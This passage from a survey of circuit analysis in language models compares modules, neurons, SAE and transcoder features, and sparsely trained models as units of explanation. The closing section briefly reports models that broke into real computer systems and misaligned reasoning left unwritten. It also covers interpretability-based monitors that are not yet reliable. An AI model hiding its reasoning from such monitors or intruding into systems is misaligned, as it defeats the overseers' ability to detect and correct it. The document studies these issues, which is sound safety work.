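High reuse also doesn't show that a module keeps one role, because an MLP block could appear in all six circuits and do a different job in each. Li and Subramani looked for task-specific modules by comparing the circuits for two tasks and separating the shared modules from those in only one circuit. For most tasks, ablating a task's exclusive modules hurt the other tasks about as much as that task, or more. The exception was addition, whose exclusive modules accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

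### Feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B using features from SAEs on the residual stream after each of its 26 layers. The table gives averages over the six tasks, except for module reuse, where it gives the range.

| Units in Gemma-2-2B | Reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
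| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Features behaved much like neurons, although the average feature circuit had 226 units and the average neuron circuit had 2,242. Most of the difference in reuse came from addition, where reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. On Boolean logic and the science questions, feature reuse was only 2% to 5%.

The low reuse is compatible with the premise that each feature keeps its meaning and role across contexts. A feature for numbers ending in 7 could have the same role in every sum and still be missing from most addition circuits, because most sums don't contain such a number. Low reuse does limit how far a circuit generalises, because a feature circuit found on some examples won't include all the features needed for the next one.

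In the IOI task, for example, ablating the 256 features in the circuit left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top tenth of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small, by contrast, recurs because it can move many different names.

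Dictionary size does not seem to be the main cause of the low reuse. Larger dictionaries have narrower features, which might recur even less, so Li and Subramani tried SAEs with four times as many features on three tasks. Reuse stayed the same on two and fell slightly on addition.

Even for a single prompt, the relevant features can depend on which output a researcher explains. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. Answers with similar meanings could have quite different feature attributions. Because the attributions were averages over the whole answer, some of the difference may reflect how the answers were worded.

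Features look better in the specificity results. Ablating a task's own feature circuit removed all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% on the colour and science questions. Ablating another task's circuit removed 26% to 31% on these tasks. This loss is still substantial, so many features, or at least some important ones, matter to more than one task. Boolean logic and IOI showed no gap between the two ablations for any kind of unit.

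### Why the two attribution methods disagree

The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their modules, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks shared 56%. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

Li and Subramani don't test why, but differences between the calculations could produce such a result. Unlike integrated gradients, relevance patching treats attention patterns as constants in its backward pass, so a module's score leaves out its effect on where later heads attend. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit would therefore score low, because they act mainly by changing where the name mover heads attend. This could also help explain why relevance patching selected more modules from later layers.

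The methods also treat neurons differently. Llama models use the activation function $\sigma(u) = u/(1+e^{-u})$, whose slope is zero at about $u = -1.28$. Relevance patching replaces the slope with the ratio $\sigma(u)/u$, which is about 0.22 at that point. A single gradient would assign no effect to a path through a neuron with this input, while relevance patching would assign it a moderate one. Averaging over several points, as integrated gradients does, reduces this difference but doesn't remove it.

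The disagreement casts doubt on any one module's place in a circuit. It affects the comparison between kinds of unit less, because modules were the most consistent and least specific kind under both methods.

### The modules that every task used

In Llama-3.2-3B, integrated gradients placed three attention heads and 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks in the circuits of all six tasks. Li and Subramani measured where these heads attend from the last token, using 16 prompts for each task, but did not analyse the MLP blocks.

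Head 4.10 puts 76% of its attention on the token that marks the start of the text, which usually means a head is inactive. Head 15.18 puts 74% on the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads do. Much of this goes to the tokens the task requires, with 34% on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in IOI. Head 9.21 divides its attention between the start of the text and the prompt, and favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

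Head 15.18 could have one general role, such as bringing the relevant words to the end of the prompt, but the evidence covers only where the head attends. To establish a single role, one would also have to show that the head copies the same kind of information on each task.

Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse may be a strength. A model that can apply the same retrieval operation to names, digits and colours may generalise better than one with separate machinery for each. Merullo and colleagues had interpreted the overlap between two tasks' circuits as a sign of a common method, but the overlap between addition and science questions shows that two tasks can share many modules without having much else in common. If the reuse is real, the circuit's lack of specificity accurately reflects the model, and it would be a mistake to call it "the addition circuit" and expect edits to affect only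 addition.

### What happens when one removes the same feature in many contexts

A more direct test of a feature's role is to remove it on many prompts and compare the effects. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using features from the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each prompt on which a feature was active, they proceeded as follows:

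1. Replace the residual stream at one position with the SAE's reconstruction, and record the logits.
2. Do the same with the feature set to zero.
3. Subtract the first set of logits from the second. The result is a vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Scale the vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.

If $v_i$ is the scaled vector for prompt $i$, the average agreement between prompts is

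$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k.$$

If removing a feature always lowers only the logit of "et", then $C = 1$. If removing a feature lowers only the logit of "apple" on one prompt and only that of "car" on another, the two effect vectors are perpendicular and $C = 0$. $C$ can be low even when the effects follow a simple pattern, such as all lying in one plane, so Hoang and colleagues also tested for several such patterns.

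They distinguished value-like features, which represent fixed information such as a fact about Paris, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. To find pointer-like features, they looked for features active on at least 90% of the examples of an in-context task, such as copying, applying invented rules or translating words. They found 239 features across four tasks and three types of SAE, counting a feature once for each task that selected it.

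Only 3 of the 239 features had effects in one consistent direction, and another 3 had effects confined to a few dimensions. The rest had diffuse effects or fitted no pattern. Yet ablating nine of the features together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, whereas ablating equally active features chosen at random left it at 93.6% on average.

A feature with a diffuse effect may still have only one role. Copying is one role, but copying "apple" changes different logits than copying "car" does. Head 9.9 likewise promotes a different name on each IOI prompt. However, establishing that a feature has a single role would require a rule that predicts its effect from the prompt, and Hoang and colleagues don't provide one for individual features.

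The value-like features are more troubling for premise 4, because we might expect a feature for France to promote "France" wherever it matters. Hoang and colleagues studied features that another method had selected for editing the country associated with a city. Among the 10,632 with enough data, 25 had effects in one consistent direction, and about 19% had effects with some low-dimensional structure. They suggest that removing a "France" feature may raise the logits of other countries on one prompt and change predictions about language on another. If so, the effect depends partly on which alternatives the prompt makes likely.

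These figures probably understate how regular the clearest features are. The method selected 12,900 features from one dictionary of about 65,000, which is almost certainly too many for all of them to represent countries. Scaling every effect to length 1 also gives tiny effects as much weight as large ones. All the features come from one layer, with 13 more layers between them and the output. Even so, the results are strong evidence against the assumption in the French-lists example, where each feature added a fixed amount to one logit and did not change the others.

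### Splitting and absorption

A feature's meaning can also depend on which other features the dictionary contains. In feature splitting, for example, a larger SAE has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single general feature. In an early case, one base64 feature split into three.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B had one feature for words starting with a capital "L" and another for words starting with a lower-case "l". They considered this split fairly harmless because researchers can easily identify both features and use them together.

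Absorption is harder to notice. Another of the SAEs had a feature that was active on most words starting with "S", but not on "short". The same SAE had a feature for "short" whose direction included a small component for starting with "S". This component was about a fifth as large as in the general feature, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of first-letter information.

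To test whether the model used this component, Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short". Ablating the "short" feature had a much larger effect than ablating any other feature. When they removed the first-letter component from the feature's direction, ablating the rest no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature therefore helps the model identify the word's first letter, which no one would expect from either its own label or the general feature's label.

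The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let the perpendicular unit vectors $p$ and $c$ be the directions for "starts with S" and "short". The activation on "short" is $p + c$. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two feature activations of 1, which add up to 2. An SAE with a single feature for the direction $(p + c)/\sqrt2$ needs only one feature activation of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, so it gets an equally exact reconstruction with a smaller penalty. The general feature still works as before on all other words starting with "S".

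Chanin and colleagues found the same behaviour in a toy model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE stopped activating the general feature whenever both occurred. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in such a hierarchy, and found it in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. Their measure covers only first letters, and probably misses many cases because it requires one absorbing feature to dominate all others.

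Because of absorption, a spelling circuit found on "snake" and "sand" can have the wrong node for "short". Absorption would also reduce reuse, although nobody has measured how much of the low reuse in feature circuits it explains.

### No canonical set of features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no dictionary size yields a complete list of indivisible features. Smaller SAEs were incomplete because they lacked features that would have improved their reconstructions. To test whether a larger SAE's features were indivisible, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of those features. Many of the directions were combinations of features from a smaller SAE.

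Suppose a small dictionary has features for circles, squares, red, blue and green. A blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have one feature for each of the six combinations of shape and colour, so a blue square activates only one. Both dictionaries describe the same activations, but only the smaller one has a separate feature for blue. Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for another way to find basic units or choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

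*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, identifies a more basic limit. If two features always occur together in the data, no method that learns only by reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A single feature with direction $a + b$ reconstructs those activations just as well as separate features for $a$ and $b$, and sparsity favours the single feature. If new text contains one without the other, the combined feature's label will no longer fit.

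### Hidden polysemanticity

Averages over a whole dictionary can also hide problems with the features that matter most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated more than 600 SAEs, taking into account how much each feature is used. It ranked features by dominance, the average share of the total activation that a feature contributes. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature. Another model call then used the explanation to rank three new texts on which the feature's activation was low, medium and high. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

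Explanations of the most dominant quarter of features ranked three texts correctly 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, and it did not appear in two of the seven types of SAE, one of which was JumpReLU, the type that Li and Subramani used. It was about 5 percentage points for TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token. The overall failure rate is more striking, at more than a third in both groups. Some of these failures may come from poor explanations of features that do have one meaning. But Zhang and Wang also found that dominant features were less pure in artificial data, where they knew the true concepts and needed no language model to judge.

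Dominant features were also about 1.6 times as likely as the average active feature to have nearly the same direction as another feature. Some of these pairs show what Zhang and Wang call feature sharding, in which an SAE divides one direction between features that are active in different contexts. In one such pair, from an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature was active on 316 tokens around "the", and the other on 57 tokens around possessives such as "whose". They had only 7 tokens in common.

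Zhang and Wang then added each feature's direction to the model's activations on prompts where neither feature was active. The additions raised the logit of "aim" by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61), and their overall effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94. The two features would therefore get nearly the same label if labeled by their effects, even though they are active in different contexts. The same SAE can also show absorption, a different pattern in which a narrower feature takes over part of a general feature's role.

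### What the error terms carry

Some of the model's behaviour may not pass through features. On Li and Subramani's prompts, the share of variance that the SAEs failed to reconstruct ranged from 6% after the first layer to 53% in layer 22. When Li and Subramani ablated features, they kept the error terms from the intact run, so any information in those terms stayed available to the model. This may have preserved accuracy in some cases, but it can't have been enough in IOI, where removing each example's own features made the right name extremely unlikely.

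Hoang and colleagues instead left the error out of both runs. This isolates the feature's effect more cleanly but measures it in a slightly altered model. Neither choice identifies what role the error plays. The error is a different vector at every position in every prompt, and a circuit that includes it as a node contains a part that nobody has interpreted in even one context.

### Holism about features

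Philosophers of language have a related dispute about words. Holists hold that an expression gets its meaning partly from its relations to other expressions, while atomists hold that it can have its meaning independently of them. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, defends a holistic picture of how language models represent words, in which a word's meaning depends on which other words lie close to it.

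Grindrod argues that real SAE features don't look like parts of meanings, and so places them in the same network of similarities as words, as units of the same standing. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the most active feature of one SAE represented forms of "grow", which left little for the other features to add. If, by contrast, "king" were made up of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader", it could get its meaning from these parts instead of from its neighbours.

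A stronger claim is that a feature has its meaning only within its whole dictionary. Grindrod doesn't argue for this, and even suggests that SAE training fits atomism better, because it produces a flat list with little information about how features are related. But absorption supports this claim. In a dictionary without a feature for "short", the feature for "starts with S" would have to cover that word too. Adding a feature for "short" can therefore change the general feature's meaning to "starts with S, except in 'short'", even if its direction stays the same.

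Defenders of features can reply that dependence on the dictionary is different from dependence on the prompt. The meaning of "blue" depends on whether a language has a separate word for turquoise, but speakers can still use "blue" consistently. Once training ends, an SAE's encoder is fixed, so the same activation vector always gives the same feature activations. Researchers can also test a hypothesis without the dictionary that suggested it, as Kissane and colleagues did when they changed "and" to "alongside". Grindrod's picture also suggests comparing dictionaries by matching features that have the same neighbours.

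The reply is right about when a feature is active, except that in a TopK SAE a strongly active feature can push another out of the top k. But it doesn't address what a feature does once it is active, which Hoang and colleagues' results show varies a great deal.

### What better training could fix

Better SAEs could reduce several of these problems. Larger dictionaries can shrink the error terms, and an objective that penalised similar directions might reduce sharding. Chanin and colleagues found that adjusting an SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to fix absorption. Matryoshka SAEs change the objective by training nested groups of features and requiring the smaller groups to reconstruct the activation on their own, which favours general features. According to Grindrod, this has been shown to counteract absorption and the merging of features such as "blue" and "square". It is not a complete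 solution, because dominant features in Zhang and Wang's Matryoshka SAEs were still about 4 points harder to explain than the rest.

Even with a perfect reconstruction, training can't separate features that always occur together in the data, although more varied data might make this possible. It also can't determine whether "blue square" should be one unit or two, because that depends on what a researcher wants to explain.

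A feature's effect varies with the prompt because of the model as well as the SAE. Later layers combine each feature with everything else in the residual stream, so even a perfectly isolated feature need not have a fixed effect on the output. Pointer-like features must have different effects on different prompts to function. A better SAE might isolate a copying feature more cleanly, but removing that feature would still lower the logit of "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another.

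## Neurons and sparsely trained models as alternative nodes

Several of the problems with features come from the dictionary, a second network that only approximates the model. The model's own neurons have no error terms and need no extra training. Researchers had mostly rejected neurons as nodes because they seemed too polysemantic and their circuits were much larger than feature circuits. Arora and colleagues found that the difference in size came largely from how earlier studies had chosen and scored the neurons.

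### Neurons before the down-projection

In Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in their study, an MLP block computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\, h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\, h), \qquad y = W_{\text{down}}\, a$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $a$ has 14,336 entries and the output $y$ has 4,096. Marks and colleagues had used the entries of outputs like $y$ as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the entries of $a$, the activations before the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$. With integrated gradients as the attribution method in both cases, this made circuits for verb agreement about 100 times smaller.

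Part of the reason may be that a circuit made of entries of $y$ needs many nodes to represent one neuron's contribution. An active neuron adds a column of $W_{\text{down}}$ to $y$, which generally changes all 4,096 entries.

Arora and colleagues suggest a deeper reason, that the nonlinearity makes the axes of $a$ special. One could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the weight matrices to compensate, and the model would give the same outputs, so the architecture doesn't favour any set of axes for $y$. Rotating $a$ is different because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately. ReLU, for example, turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$.

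Researchers call axes like those of $a$ a privileged basis. Such a basis makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. The attribution scores are consistent with this alignment. They varied more for activations than for other vectors and included more extreme values, so fewer neurons accounted for the same total effect.

### How relevance patching scores a neuron

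With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues eliminated this difference by using relevance patching (RelP), which Li and Subramani later compared with integrated gradients. RelP runs the model normally, but in the backward pass it treats attention weights, normalisation scales and each neuron's ratio $s = \sigma(g)/g$ as constants, where $g$ is the neuron's entry in $W_{\text{gate}}\,h$. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. A neuron's score is the resulting gradient times the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts.

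The halving, called the half rule, prevents double counting. If $u$ is the neuron's entry in $W_{\text{up}}\,h$, its activation is $sgu$. Multiplying $g$ by its gradient gives $g \cdot su$, and multiplying $u$ by its gradient gives $u \cdot sg$. Each equals the whole activation, so their sum is twice the activation. Without the half rule, the attribution for a path through ten MLP blocks would be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times too large.

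RelP needs one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients used ten in these experiments. Its approximations affect only the choice of neurons, because Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on the unmodified model. Circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete on verb agreement, matching circuits of SAE features from MLP outputs. Neuron activations also did well in two Gemma 2 models, and when the researchers selected neurons without contrast prompts. On edges between whole modules, RelP tied with ordinary attribution patching for the best average score on the *MIB* benchmark, so it isn't clearly better for every kind of node.

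The 200 neurons don't do the task alone, because the test ablated other MLP neurons and left the attention heads running. Connections are also much less sparse than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, far too many for a person to read.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues tested whether neuron circuits can reveal steps of reasoning by asking the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had earlier used cross-layer transcoders to trace these steps in another model.

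RelP selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in an earlier project. They sorted these into six groups that matched the Anthropic ones: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", mostly in the way the labels suggest. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

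These 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because they were easy to interpret. Some group names also fit their neurons only for this question. For example, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

A neuron in layer 23 had a steadier role. Its description was about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. When Arora and colleagues scaled its activation across all the questions, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. The neuron thus seems to help turn a state into its capital in many questions, though all the questions had the same form.

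None of this shows that the neurons are monosemantic. A neuron that responds to both plural nouns and Korean text could be an excellent node in a verb-agreement circuit because the prompts contain no Korean. Small circuits also needn't recur across examples. Li and Subramani found that an example's top neurons seldom belonged to the task's shared circuit, even with RelP.

### Neurons on ordinary text

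In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, looked at this question more directly. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons. For each neuron they studied, they traced which earlier neurons made it active and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

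This is better evidence about roles than a list of top examples, because a mode includes what the model does with the neuron's output. Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. From the description alone, a language model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, but this task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron.

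The results mainly concern strong activations, which could make neurons look more monosemantic than they are. Bricken and colleagues had warned that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their strongest examples. Tigges and colleagues respond that weak activations matter little, since ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. However, an average over ordinary text can hide a large effect on a rare task.

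*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found the same dependence on activation strength in Gemma 3 4B. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when the test used only their strongest activations, but noticeably harder when it sampled the whole range.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for polysemantic neurons and superposition. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately because they can have different meanings. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function and another 7% have two related functions. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

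One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He regards such growth as generalisation. The neuron's history explains how its meanings are connected, but predicting the effect of ablating it still requires knowing all of them.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire pieces, focuses instead on the prompts. Researchers originally studied mechanisms partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had seen yet. A neuron with one role on ordinary text might have another in the unusual situations that matter most for this purpose.

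### Transcoder features that match neurons

If many neurons already have fairly clear meanings, a transcoder might simply rediscover them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested this on 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. It defines a neuron feature as one whose read and write directions are both close to those of a single neuron (cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7). In late layers, neuron features made up around half of the features active at any time, and they tended to be active on the same tokens as their neurons. Their share of the dictionary was smaller, because they were active more than ten times as often as other features. They were much less common in early layers.

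A neuron feature isn't always an exact copy of its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron. The transcoder may therefore make a neuron look cleaner partly by dropping its weaker activations.

The remaining features can represent things that no single neuron does. The researchers looked for units that detect 1,500 common two-word phrases. The transcoder feature they selected for a phrase was most active on that phrase in 75.6% of cases, which was almost never true of neurons. In another example, three polysemantic neurons in Gemma 3 4B were active when the model translated the Russian word for "red". The transcoder combined small groups of neurons into features that responded specifically to red.

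But many of the remaining features seem to depend on how the transcoder was trained. When the researchers trained two transcoders with a million features each, differing only in their random starting values, about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. Nearly half of these were neuron features.

The researchers also compared how small changes in the input would change the outputs of the MLP block and the transcoder. On a scale where 1 means the two outputs change in the same direction, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, and the other features scored about 0.05. Even 0.3 is low, so the transcoder can predict an MLP block's output without responding to changes as the block does. This makes it risky to treat a path through the other features as a step in the model's own computation, although the test covers only very small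 changes.

The other features do improve reconstruction. But sparse versions of the blocks' own neurons have a larger reconstruction error than transcoders, and with a trained linear correction they still preserve the model's predictions better. So some of what transcoders learn seems to matter little for the model's predictions.

### Training models with few connections

Clean units would not be enough to make a model readable. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, view neurons less favourably than Cammarata does. They point out that even perfect features would leave accidental weights between unrelated features, such as those Ameisen and colleagues found in cross-layer transcoders.

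One response is to train a model with few nonzero weights from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which made it harder to spread one concept over many coordinates.

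For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still choose correctly between two possible next tokens. The nodes were individual neurons, single coordinates inside attention heads, and the points where modules read from or write to the residual stream. Every other node was fixed at its average value over the training text. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from dense models that predicted code equally well.

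In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second.
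4. The copied signal determines which mark the model predicts.

The four main components of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the task uses 9 of them. Anything else these components do has to pass through the other 32, so a researcher could check them all, which is impractical for a head or neuron in an ordinary model. But in a second circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested, the six main components have 283 edges, and parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217.

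The nesting circuit predicted behaviour outside the task's usual prompts. It estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. Gao and colleagues found that long lists did make the full model close nested lists incorrectly, and that dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Across the whole range of training text, however, only some nodes were strictly monosemantic. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

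A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability. Removing more weights from a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

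They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to exchange activations through bridges, small networks that translate between them before each attention layer and MLP block. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark after a double one. A similar edit for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

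These edits show that the dense model has a direction with the expected effect, but not that it uses the same circuit. A bridge is also a kind of SAE, as Gao and colleagues note, so imperfect translation brings back the problem of error terms.

### A transformer with known units

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) kept ordinary weights but limited how many neurons could be active. Each of their model's five MLP blocks has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active ones contribute at each token. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model.

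A language model was prompted to describe each neuron from its strongest examples, then prompted again to decide from that description whether the neuron was active in new examples. The decisions were correct 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same prediction loss and 50% for guessing. A dense model with the same number of neurons reached 66.7%, so the improvement came mainly from limiting activity. The test measures whether a neuron's activity is predictable across the stories, but not whether its effect is the same each time.

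Korznikov and colleagues also found small circuits for individual predictions. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability of "eat". For 14 of 15 other prompts, at most 50 neurons met the same standard, and the median was 12. Each circuit explains one prompt, so the small size of these circuits doesn't show that different prompts share units.

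The model is most useful as a testbed because researchers know exactly which vectors its MLP blocks add together. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer and compared the learned output directions with the true ones. Both had the correct number of features and the correct number active, numbers that nobody knows for an ordinary model. The average cosine similarity to the closest match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Transcoders therefore look like the better choice for recovering an MLP block's units, but even under these favourable conditions the match was far from perfect.

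They then trained a dense block with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its associated activity from about 150 sparse neurons. For one dense neuron, the most influential sparse neurons dealt with body parts after "own", verbs after "they", and time expressions after "upon".

Here compression clearly produced neurons with unrelated meanings, whereas Cammarata argues that networks with less capacity learn broader concepts instead. Both could happen, in different models. The dense block only had to imitate an existing set of sparse neurons, while training an ordinary model also determines what it represents.

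### The five kinds of unit compared

| Unit | What supplies it | Error term | Extra training | Evidence of one role across contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | The architecture | None | None | Good for a few heads, such as 10.7 in GPT-2 Small; many others have several roles |
| MLP neuron | The architecture | None | None | In one recent model, most have one dominant role when strongly active; weaker activity is more mixed |
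| SAE feature | A learned dictionary | Yes | One dictionary for each activation studied | Many have clear meanings, but their effects vary between prompts |
| Transcoder feature | A learned replacement for an MLP block | Yes | One transcoder for each block, or one set across layers | Fixed connection weights; in late layers, many match neurons, while most others change between training runs |
| Unit of a sparse model | An architecture trained to be sparse | None, unless a bridge links it to a dense model | A new model, at 100 to 1,000 times the usual cost if the weights are sparse | Some nodes have one meaning on all the training text; researchers have tested only small models |

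The case for using neurons as nodes is stronger than it was two years ago, but it covers only MLP blocks. Attention heads have no comparable set of small, built-in units with an elementwise nonlinearity, so researchers who want finer nodes there still depend on learned ones.

### Current practice

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining models by breaking them into interpretable parts, which had proven difficult. The team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as explaining why a model misbehaved and detecting misaligned reasoning that it doesn't write down. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues,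 2025).

These decisions only partly reflect a judgment of circuit analysis. Lindsey also cites new needs, such as investigating models that broke into real computer systems, and evidence that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.
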